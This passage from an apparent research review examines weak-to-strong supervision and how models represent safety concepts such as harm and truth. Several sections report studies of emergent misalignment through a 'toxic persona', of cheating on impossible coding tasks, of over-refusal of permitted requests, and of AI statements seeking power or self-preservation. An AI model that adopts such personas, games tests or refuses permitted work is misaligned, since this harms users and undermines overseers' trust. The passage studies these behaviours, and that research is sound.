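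Wang and colleagues found that concept with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

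The features seem to come from particular kinds of writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in open models, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. Besides having a harmful theme, the examples apparently had to show how someone answers questions, or be phrased the way a model would phrase them.

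Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the question-and-answer format matters more than AI phrasing. But training on the most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may be general damage to earlier safety training.

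It is still puzzling that a model would adopt a bad character when it could just learn to give bad car advice. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution, adopting the bad character, much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues' own results agree. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning schedules, and no schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. But they varied only the schedule, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

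*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training a model on bad advice also changes its unrelated behaviour. In the first, bad advice is evidence about who is writing, so training on it changes how the model represents the writer, which affects everything the model writes. In the second, the change is a side effect, because some of the weights that training alters also happen to control unrelated behaviour. The first explanation resembles the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. A careless or malicious writer affects a whole document, so tracking the kind of writer helps predict many words at once.

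To test the first explanation, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. Before any training on bad advice, the directions in which the activations differed between the prompts overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment does not show that the directions control only the spread from bad advice to broad misalignment. Nadaf started from a finished assistant, so it is unclear whether the directions came from pretraining.

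*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned text in pretraining. More of it barely changed how far misalignment spread from an easy task. For a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Pretraining text may therefore matter most for behaviour that is difficult to learn from a few examples.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a persona appears in one subject predicts how often it appears in another, along a regular curve. We would expect this if the same trait drove both.

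Other results suggest caution about the size of the effect. In one of Nadaf's tests, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time. Models trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time, although in the original experiment that presentation had largely removed the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, mainly because the good examples differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The broad shift has appeared in too many models to dismiss, but its size in any one experiment does not reliably show how salient a concept is.

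### Training on beneficial traits

A model might pick out a good character as easily as a bad one. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study from June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this by replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits. The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains such as health and law. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

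The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. A second model, which received only health conversations in the special 5%, still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

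The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of conversations in bringing out the beneficial traits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded those traits, the model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

The model also refused more often, declining 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations (up from 13.2%) and 2.7% of everyday requests (up from 1.5%). These extra refusals do not explain the gains, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

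These results make it hard to argue that safety concepts in general are too obscure for training to find. They are weaker evidence about weak labels, because the rewards came from detailed criteria written for each conversation, which specify good behaviour much more fully than a right-or-wrong label from an unreliable supervisor. The study also doesn't show that good behaviour is a single concept. Across OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. The main common factor explained 28% of the variation, which is more than chance would produce but leaves most of the variation to narrower traits.

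The bad-advice experiments have a similar limitation. Their training examples were consistently bad, so they were all evidence of the same kind of writer, whereas a weak supervisor's labels are a mixture of good and bad. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. A student could treat mixed labels as noisy evidence of a careful writer or as accurate evidence of a mediocre one, and pretraining text contains plenty of both kinds of writer.

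### Which safety concepts pretraining should favour

The predictions below are inferences from the evidence above about how often concepts appear in text and whether simpler features can substitute for them. None of these studies measured the salience of all these concepts in one model.

| Concept | Help in predicting text | Likely substitute | Expected salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of common facts | Frequent, because texts repeat the facts and reliable statements cluster | How often texts repeat the claim | High |
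| Malicious or careless writer | Frequent, because character affects a whole document | Tone | High |
| Plainly dangerous request | Fairly frequent in warnings, news and fiction | Alarming words | High, but mixed with wording |
| Truth that contradicts a common misconception | Rare, because most texts repeat the mistake | Common belief | Low |
| Whether an assistant reports its own beliefs | Very rare, because text seldom reveals them | Sounding sincere | Low |
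| A particular clause of a developer's policy | Very rare | Topic | Low |

Honesty is a difficult case. Pretraining should produce a clear concept of a deceptive character, because novels and court reports contain many liars and knowing that a character is lying helps a reader predict later events. But human writing does not describe what a particular model believes, so that concept may not cover a model that misreports its own beliefs while sounding sincere.

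Capability concepts also vary in salience. The sentiment of a film review affects most of its words, so tracking it helps a model predict the text. Whether a long calculation is correct also affects what follows, but checking it takes many steps, and truth probes trained on simple facts transferred badly to such problems. A safety concept like malice could easily be more salient than the correctness of a long calculation.

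Whether a trait concerns safety or capability is therefore a poor guide to whether weak labels can bring it out. A supervisor who wants an assistant to avoid helping poisoners can probably rely on a concept the model already uses. But suppose the supervisor wants the assistant to explain tax law in general and decline to advise on a particular tax return. Almost no pretraining text follows that boundary, so the student would have to learn it from the labels, and the supervisor's mistakes would matter much more.

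## Harm as a model understands it and harm as a policy defines it

A model learns its concept of harm from ordinary human writing, while a developer's labels often follow a content policy with exceptions and limits that the developer chose. The match premise requires the concept and the labels to agree. They agree on flagrant cases such as bomb-making instructions but differ on many others, and a student that recovers its own concept perfectly will still get those other cases wrong under the policy.

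Putting the policy in the prompt reduces the problem. Current models follow written policies, though imperfectly. No one has yet tested whether weak labels would train a student to follow one.

### Three requests under two sets of rules

An assistant might receive these three requests. A person with a kidney condition asks how much ibuprofen they can safely take. A novelist wants an extremely gory battle scene. A manager wants a practice phishing email for staff who have agreed to be tested.

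Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out medical information that conflicts with medical consensus or evidence-based practice, so an accurate answer about ibuprofen is acceptable. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 were stricter and prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

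The positions reverse for the battle scene. Google bars gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", including excessive gore. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also bars extreme gore but makes an exception for artistic contexts.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars content that facilitates phishing, and the clause does not mention consent. OpenAI bars help with illicit behaviour, but a phishing test run with consent is not illicit. OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

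| Request | Google | OpenAI, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dose question | Allowed if accurate | Barred |
| Gory scene for a novel | Barred | Allowed |
| Phishing email for a consented test | Barred | Allowed |

A linear probe gives each request a single score, w · h. Suppose the two companies share the direction w, but each sets its own threshold above which a request counts as harmful. The phishing test must score higher than the dose question to fit Google's labels and lower to fit OpenAI's, so no single direction can fit both sets of labels, wherever the thresholds are.

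A separate direction for each company could fit the table, but that would show very little, because with thousands of activations a probe can fit almost any labelling of three requests.

These labels come from strict readings of the rules. Google also considers artistic and educational context, so a reviewer might allow the battle scene. OpenAI's rule on advice applied to how people used its products and didn't necessarily change what the model would do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request and that the update was mostly a change in wording. A supervisor who follows the written rule and one who copies ChatGPT's behaviour could therefore label the same request differently.

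OpenAI has since changed the rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar people from building or offering tools that give others such advice without a professional's involvement, so someone asking about their own medicine no longer seems to break the rule. One direction could now fit both companies' labels for the three requests, with a lower threshold for Google. But OpenAI also bars political campaigning, which the Gemini guidelines do not mention. If a request for a campaign leaflet replaced the dose question, one direction would again fail to fit both companies' labels.

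### What examples can teach and what a policy has to state

Some policy distinctions depend on concepts that a model probably has. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but decline if the person wants to know how much explosive to buy. It should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, but not tell a thief how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could misuse the advice to the shopkeeper.

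The two members of each pair contain overlapping information and differ mainly in the person's stated intent. Crime reports and novels often discuss intent, so a few labelled pairs might be enough to train a model to take intent into account, even if some of the labels were wrong.

Other rules do not follow from the model's concepts. OpenAI prohibits using its models to supply labels, scores or rankings for training a competing model. Under the ordinary idea of harm, grading essays for a rival developer is no different from grading them for a teacher.

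Sometimes the label depends on information that isn't in the request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* reserves authorised penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, for certain access tiers, including one for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive security. If two people send the same request and only one has this access, a classifier that sees only the request will mislabel one of the requests.

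A model's concept of harm also doesn't determine numerical limits. In one case in *Jev-Guard*, a 2026 study of checking AI agents' actions against editable policies, a limit on keeping data falls from 90 days to 30. If the limit could be anywhere from 1 to 365 days, nine correct labels would be enough to find it, provided each one tested the middle of the remaining range. But a supervisor who still applied the old limit would mislabel every case from 31 to 90 days, and because these labels would be consistent, the student would have no basis for correcting them. A sentence stating the new limit would solve the problem.

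Mismatch can make recovery look poor even when elicitation works. Suppose a supervisor applies a policy correctly to 80% of requests, the strong ceiling is 96%, and the student's concept of harm agrees with the policy on 88%. A student that learns to apply this concept perfectly, and nothing else, has a PGR of

(88 − 80) / (96 − 80) = 0.5

If the supervisor's accuracy rises to 90%, the same student has a PGR of −2/6, or about −0.33, meaning it would be more accurate if it copied the supervisor.

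### When the model's concept is broader than the policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how closely models' own ideas of harm match a social network's. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the network's policy and asked models that can read text and images to do the same. Some models received only short definitions of labels such as "rude" and "intolerance". Others also received the reasons behind the policy, its detailed rules, or both.

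On 1,000 random posts, models with only the definitions flagged far more content than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models therefore seem to represent these harms more broadly than Bluesky defines them. The detailed rules came from the company that automates some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky does not publish the rules for its human moderators.

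Over-refusal is a similar problem, in which assistants decline requests that their developers want them to answer. Declining to explain how to kill a Python process is a mistake under any sensible policy. Declining to write the gory battle scene, however, is over-refusal under OpenAI's rules and correct under a strict reading of Google's. A better general understanding of harm would help the assistant with the Python question, but it would still need to know which policy applies to the battle scene.

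Researchers disagree about how models represent harmless requests that they wrongly refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that models cannot effectively distinguish these requests from malicious ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that over-refusal directions differ between tasks and span several dimensions. On that account, removing one refusal direction everywhere disrupts safety without cleanly fixing over-refusal, and labels for one task may help little with another.

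*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to separate harmful and harmless requests more clearly, while keeping this training from interfering with refusals of harmful ones. The method substantially reduces over-refusal and preserves safety, which is evidence that training can fix a poor match between a model's understanding of harm and a policy's definition. Someone still has to decide which requests count as harmful, and for many borderline requests that is a policy decision.

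### Anthropic's comparison of specific and general principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether a very general idea of good behaviour could replace a list of rules. They had a language model choose the better of two responses according to a written principle, then trained preference models, which score responses, on those choices.

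The trait model learned from principles about five specific behaviours, such as stating a desire for power or self-preservation. Other preference models learned from general principles that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. At 175 billion parameters, these general models detected several of the unwanted behaviours nearly as well as the trait model. They did much worse on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is less connected to the good of humanity, so a supervisor who wanted to discourage it would have to name it explicitly.

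The researchers also tested the models on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers agreed on which response was more harmless. Larger trait models were better at detecting the five behaviours but worse at predicting the crowdworkers' judgments. Two sets of labels that both concern AI safety can therefore teach a model different concepts of harm, and increasing the model's size does not necessarily reduce the difference.

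Part of this decline could come from the narrow range of training questions. However, one general model trained on the same questions and responses as the trait model, with only the principles changed, predicted the crowdworkers' judgments better. More varied questions helped further. Kundu and colleagues concluded that general principles can replace part of a long list of specific ones, though specific principles still give finer control. These models are old, and the labels came from a large model applying a principle, so the study doesn't show what would happen with labels from a weak supervisor.

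### How the published rules have changed

The companies' own documents have not settled whether rules should be general or specific. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the February 2025 version as covering every reason the company intended its models to refuse. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged.

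Relying more on judgment makes the model's own concept of harm more useful, because that concept is closer to what the developer is asking for. But the companies have also changed many specific rules. OpenAI's policies of November 2026 clarified the restrictions on training competing models and narrowed the rule on advice. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic replaced a blanket ban on political content with narrower restrictions. Anthropic also prohibited compromising computer networks, but still allows people to look for vulnerabilities with consent.

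A student model trained on last year's labels would have learned last year's rules, and it would need more training each time developers corrected the labels. This is one reason developers have built classifiers that take the current policy as input for each decision.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

The best reply to the mismatch problem is that if the policy is in the prompt, weak labels only have to train the student to apply the text, and capable models are good at reading. The labels don't need to pick out a concept of harm. The prompt would also state the rule, which the instruction in the sun-poem test did not mention. The student might then read a complicated exception correctly even if its supervisor misread it.

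A model that applies a policy's definition of harm has to change its verdict when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) measures this in image classifiers by pairing two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. The classifier gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A classifier that applies the same concept of harm under every policy will get exactly half of the verdicts right but no credit for any pair. Random guessing would get credit for a quarter of the pairs on average.

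*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions break a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. This is good evidence that the models use the policy in their judgments.

The same models also reacted to changes that should not have mattered. The researchers reworded policies and had three people confirm that the meaning was the same. They also ran the original prompt several times to measure random variation. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this variation, and moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive change for three of the four main models. Weng and colleagues' figures show a much larger reaction to changes in meaning than to rewording, although they describe the two as comparable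 in strength. In a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than random variation did.

A model that reads the policy may also apply it inconsistently. In the case from *Jev-Guard* (2026), the system gave separate verdicts on compliance and safety. When the limit fell to 30 days, the safety verdict correctly changed to unsafe, but the system still judged the action compliant. For data kept for 14 days, which both limits allow, only the compliance verdict was correct.

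Classifiers built to read policies have had mixed results:

- *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about whatever criteria an operator writes, and reports an F1 of 91.3% on a detailed set of harm categories. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of random posts, although only 2.7% were harmful. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the related general-purpose model.
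- In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger policy-reading model gave the right label under every supplied policy for 46.3% of inputs. The model it was based on managed 32.5%. This measure is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only about 47%.

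OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. Labels evidently contain information about how to apply a policy that the models do not get from the policy's text. This limits the reply, because these labels were high-quality.

In the closest test of imperfect labels, Majumdar and colleagues gave models examples of Bluesky's past moderation decisions instead of its detailed rules. Human annotators judged only 83.7% of a sample of flagged posts to be harmful. With ten typical examples of each label and ten safe posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, compared with 0.60 when it had the full written policy. Bluesky's own system, which supplied the examples, scored 0.22.

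This is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than training on weak labels. Choosing typical examples probably removed many of the labelling mistakes. Bluesky's system mostly failed by missing harmful posts, and the safe examples were unlikely to include any of those because they came from verified organisations. Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so all the scores are imprecise. Several other models also did worse with examples than with the written policy.

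Fine-tuning could make a model less responsive to the policy. If the policy is the same in every training example, the model can learn where it draws the line and stop relying on the text. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on one set of harm categories, may show this effect. Given Bluesky's full policy, it had an F1 of 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it came from.

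Varying the policy during training should discourage the student from learning a fixed concept of harm. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests classifiers on policies they did not see in training. In a weak-to-strong version, a weak supervisor would label content under several policies, and the student would train on those labels with the relevant policy in each prompt. The student would then be tested on pairs whose correct labels reverse under a new policy. A student that had learned a fixed concept of harm would fail on these pairs, while one that had learned to read policies should do well, including on exceptions that the supervisor tends to misread.

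### Why truth is easier to match

A statement about where Chicago is has the same correct label at Google, OpenAI and Bluesky, so if supervisors at all three pooled their labels, independent mistakes would tend to cancel out. Pooling policy labels can also cancel out correct labels, because policies differ. For each of the three requests in the table, one company allows it and the other bars it, and neither has made a mistake.

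Labelling truth also requires some conventions, such as whether a statement about Frodo can count as true. But once supervisors agree on them, the facts or the story determine the correct label in most cases, and a capable student model may have learned that material better than the supervisor has.

Under some safety rules, a student model could also use what it knows to correct its supervisor's labels. Under Google's rule on medical information, the label for an answer about ibuprofen depends on whether the answer is accurate, so a student that knows the right dose could correct a supervisor who doesn't. Knowing the dose would not have helped under OpenAI's rule of October 2025, because the label depended on whether a professional was involved.

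## Whether linear separability predicts success with weak labels

The argument for weak labels is that if a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, training on faulty labels can get the model to use that concept. Experiments support this only partly. A student needs to represent the correct answers, but students that represent them equally well can recover very different shares of the performance gap, depending on whether they also represent the supervisor's mistakes.

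### Probes before and after weak training

In the weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probes on a strong model's final-layer activations. The accuracies below are averages over a subset of their general language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
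| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The difference between 72% and 82% means that the base model's last layer did not represent the best available answers in a fully linear form, so a probe there can understate what the model is able to learn. The difference might have been smaller at another layer, since truth probes often work best in a network's middle layers.

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of that gap. Training on these labels made the correct answers easier to read even though the labels were often wrong. Linear structure was therefore partly a result of weak training, although the usual argument treats it as a precondition. Some of the rise may come from the model adapting to the format of the tasks, which could have been tested by fine-tuning a copy on shuffled labels.

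The 78% probe also clearly beat the student's own answers after the same weak training, so the student's activations contained correct answers that the student did not output. The probe needed correct labels, which the supervisor doesn't have, but Burns and colleagues suggest using weak labels twice, first to make a concept more linear and then to train a probe.

These averages can't show whether tasks with better probes also had higher PGR. The full set of 22 tasks included four on ethics, but the researchers removed the dataset names from their plots for confidentiality.

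### Models trained to give wrong answers

Correct answers can stay readable even when training has taught a model to give wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In one dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

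The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's labels and 1 is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, scored 0.75. CCS, which looks for a direction that gives opposite answers opposite values, scored 0.54, but only 0.15 when trained on all the examples, including Bob's.

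Mallen and colleagues call this measure PGR, but it compares the AUROC of probes, so its values can't be compared with those from weak-to-strong training. The models had also been trained on correct labels in every dataset, through Alice's prompts. A student trained by a weak supervisor gets no such prompts, and its training may do less to preserve the correct answers.

Generalisation was most reliable in the middle layers and became less predictable later in the network, which is another reason to be careful with results from the last layer. A probe trained on correct labels could still detect truth there, with an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's.

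### Equal separability, unequal recovery

A small experiment by Burns and colleagues tests the inference most directly, because it keeps the student's activations the same and changes only the supervisor's mistakes. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of these activations. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made.

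The student improved very little on its supervisor. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random to make a second set with the same error rate as the supervisor's. A student trained on this set was much more accurate than its labels. A probe trained on correct labels would have scored the same in both cases, so separability could not have predicted the difference.

In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy from before those errors were added. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

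Probe results seem to be a fair guide to fine-tuning results here. When Burns and colleagues froze both models in their ordinary experiments and trained only a linear classifier on each, accuracy was lower than with fine-tuning but followed similar trends.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for how much a student loses by learning from a weak model. It covers students that train a linear layer on fixed representations:

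PredGap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

PredGap is the average squared difference between the predictions of a student trained on weak labels and those of the same model trained on correct ones. If the ceiling model is almost perfect, PredGap is also the student's error. The other symbols are as follows:

- y is the list of correct labels for the n examples that the supervisor labels.
- P_w keeps the part of such a list that the weak model can produce from the main features of its representations.
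- I leaves the list unchanged, so (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct labels that the weak model misses.
- P_s keeps whatever the strong model can produce from its own main features.

P_s(I − P_w) therefore isolates what the strong model can learn but the weak model cannot. When the weak model misses something, its labels contain a pattern of errors, and the student learns that pattern if its own features can express it.

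To calculate P_w, the researchers compare the weak model's representations of every pair of examples. This gives an n × n matrix of inner products, K_w, which they divide by n:

P_w = (K_w/n)(K_w/n + λ_w I)⁻¹

Here λ_w measures regularisation, meaning anything that stops the model from fitting its labels exactly. If a feature has strength v in this matrix, P_w keeps a fraction v/(v + λ_w) of it, as in ridge regression. P_s has the same form for the strong model.

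One of the paper's examples shows why the student's separability isn't enough. Suppose the correct label is a number y, and the weak model's only useful feature is

q = √0.6 · y + √0.4 · z

where z is unrelated to y and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The weak model's best prediction is √0.6 · q, or 0.6y + 0.49z. It is wrong by 0.4y − 0.49z, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. A student that represents y but not z can learn only the 0.6y. Its error is 0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16, and because the ceiling's error is zero, it recovers 60% of the gap.

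If the student also represents z, it can reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, so it recovers nothing. A probe trained on correct labels would classify perfectly in both students. If the task were only to say whether y is positive, the first student would get every case right, because 0.6y always has the same sign as y.

In the paper's full version of this example, both models also have a very large number of weak, random features. The student can use them to match almost all of the supervisor's outputs on the training data, including the mistakes, and still have an error of only 0.16 on new examples, because the matches depend on chance patterns in the training data that do not recur. A student can therefore fit its weak labels closely without learning the supervisor's errors in a way that affects its later behaviour.

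### Predicting recovery without labels

The formula needs correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Xue and colleagues therefore also used a worst-case version, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the operation can scale any list of labels. They tested whether it predicts students' errors in three settings.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
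| MolBERT, a model of chemical structures | 150 small transformers | Properties of molecules | Final linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 similar models | Moral judgments | Final linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. Among supervisors of Qwen-7B with no more than 8,000 activation dimensions, the measure still predicted the student's error well, while the number of dimensions predicted it poorly. The Qwen-7B results are the most impressive because the theory doesn't cover fine-tuning the whole model, but they also relied most on improvised choices, since the researchers had to decide which activations to treat as the model's representations. In every setting, they also had to choose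 a cut-off for the main features and a regularisation value.

Each test held the student fixed and varied the supervisor, so the results can help a developer choose a supervisor, but they don't show which concepts a given supervisor can bring out. The label-free measure couldn't show this in any case, because its value for the same two models and texts is the same whether the labels mark truth, harm or sentence length. The full formula does distinguish between concepts, because it includes y.

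### Learning the concept without the mistakes

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, take the idea that labels only have to point at a concept and turn it into a statistical model. In their account, a strong model is a mixture of concepts, each with its own way of answering:

p(answer | question) = Σ α_k · p(answer | question, concept k)

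The weights α_k measure how much the model relies on each concept. The supervisor's labels are based on the right concept but contain errors. Ideally, the student would learn from them only which concept to use, and then answer with its own knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning cannot do this reliably, because it trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's errors along with the concept.

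The paper's alternative is to put weakly labelled examples in a prompt, ask the untrained strong model to answer new questions in the same way, and fine-tune it on those answers. In the theory, the error from choosing a wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If the supervisor's mistakes are pure noise, doubling the total variance of the labels around the correct values doubles the number of examples needed for the same bound.

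In one experiment, researchers used answers from weak models to get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon, a small model, answered like a pirate but wrongly named John Wayne. Given other examples of Falcon's answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 directly on the weak models' answers, its replies were much less accurate than the original model's.

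This is encouraging for traits that are easy to distinguish from the supervisor's mistakes, such as talking like a pirate when the mistakes are about films. The proof similarly assumes that the concepts are unrelated and that the supervisor's errors are not biased toward any wrong concept. A supervisor whose factual errors follow a political pattern would violate that assumption.

A later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), reaches a less optimistic result. It proves that under more general conditions, both ordinary weak training and the prompting method leave some error that more data can't remove. The strong model has no information about the supervisor's biases, so it sometimes infers the wrong concept from the examples. An idealised third procedure would converge on the right answers, but the researchers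 present it to prove that better methods could exist, not as a practical method.

Neither paper requires the concept to be linear. Both mainly assume that the strong model can already produce the right behaviour, which is easier to check with a prompt than with a probe. The earlier paper also argues that weak supervision has succeeded only if the student beats the same strong model without that supervision. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students of very weak supervisors sometimes failed that test.

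### Letting the student overrule its labels

If the student already represents the right answer, training could give its own judgment some weight. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to their training objective does this by replacing each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's current verdict

The weak label is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", and the student's verdict is either 1 or 0. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the labels have the most influence at the start, when the student's own verdicts carry little weight.

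Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75 and a verdict of 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student becomes more confident in its correct answer. If the student had been wrong, the same rule would have reinforced its mistake.

The confidence term helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest, raising median PGR to nearly 0.8. It slightly worsened results for smaller students. It also helped little when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, where average PGR was only about 0.05.

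*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found no benefit from a version of this method when a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised Llama-3 8B. With a budget for about 650 weak labels, average accuracy was 70% with ordinary fine-tuning and 69% with the confidence term. Putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy to 75%.

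The accuracy of the labels in the prompt made little difference, so the examples probably did not teach the model the right answers. Mallen and Belrose think the examples made the task more salient, though they did not measure salience directly.

The confidence term can also hinder training meant to change a model's behavior. Somerstep and colleagues could not alter the training objective for OpenAI's models, so they imitated the term by training GPT-4o-mini on both the supervisor's answer and its own answer to each question. With a Llama 2 supervisor, its answers on TruthfulQA scored 7.92 out of 10 for content but 2.38 for pirate style. The prompting method scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. Training for harmlessness may pose the same difficulty, because developers often want a model to stop doing what it does by default.

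The confidence term has another weakness for safety data. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for the student's verdict so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced tasks. Harmful requests, however, are usually a small minority. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of "yes" verdicts from the weak labels, but that estimate would be too low if the supervisor missed many harmful requests.

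### Methods found by automated researchers

The highest scores for methods that use the student's activations come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Wen and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the problem for a combined 800 hours. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on picking the better of two chat replies. The human researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

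One of the agents' methods started from a CCS truth direction and reached 0.93. It works as follows:

1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, and use CCS to find a direction in its activations that reverses when the order does.
2. Use the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better".
3. Train the student mainly on examples where the CCS probe and the weak label agree.
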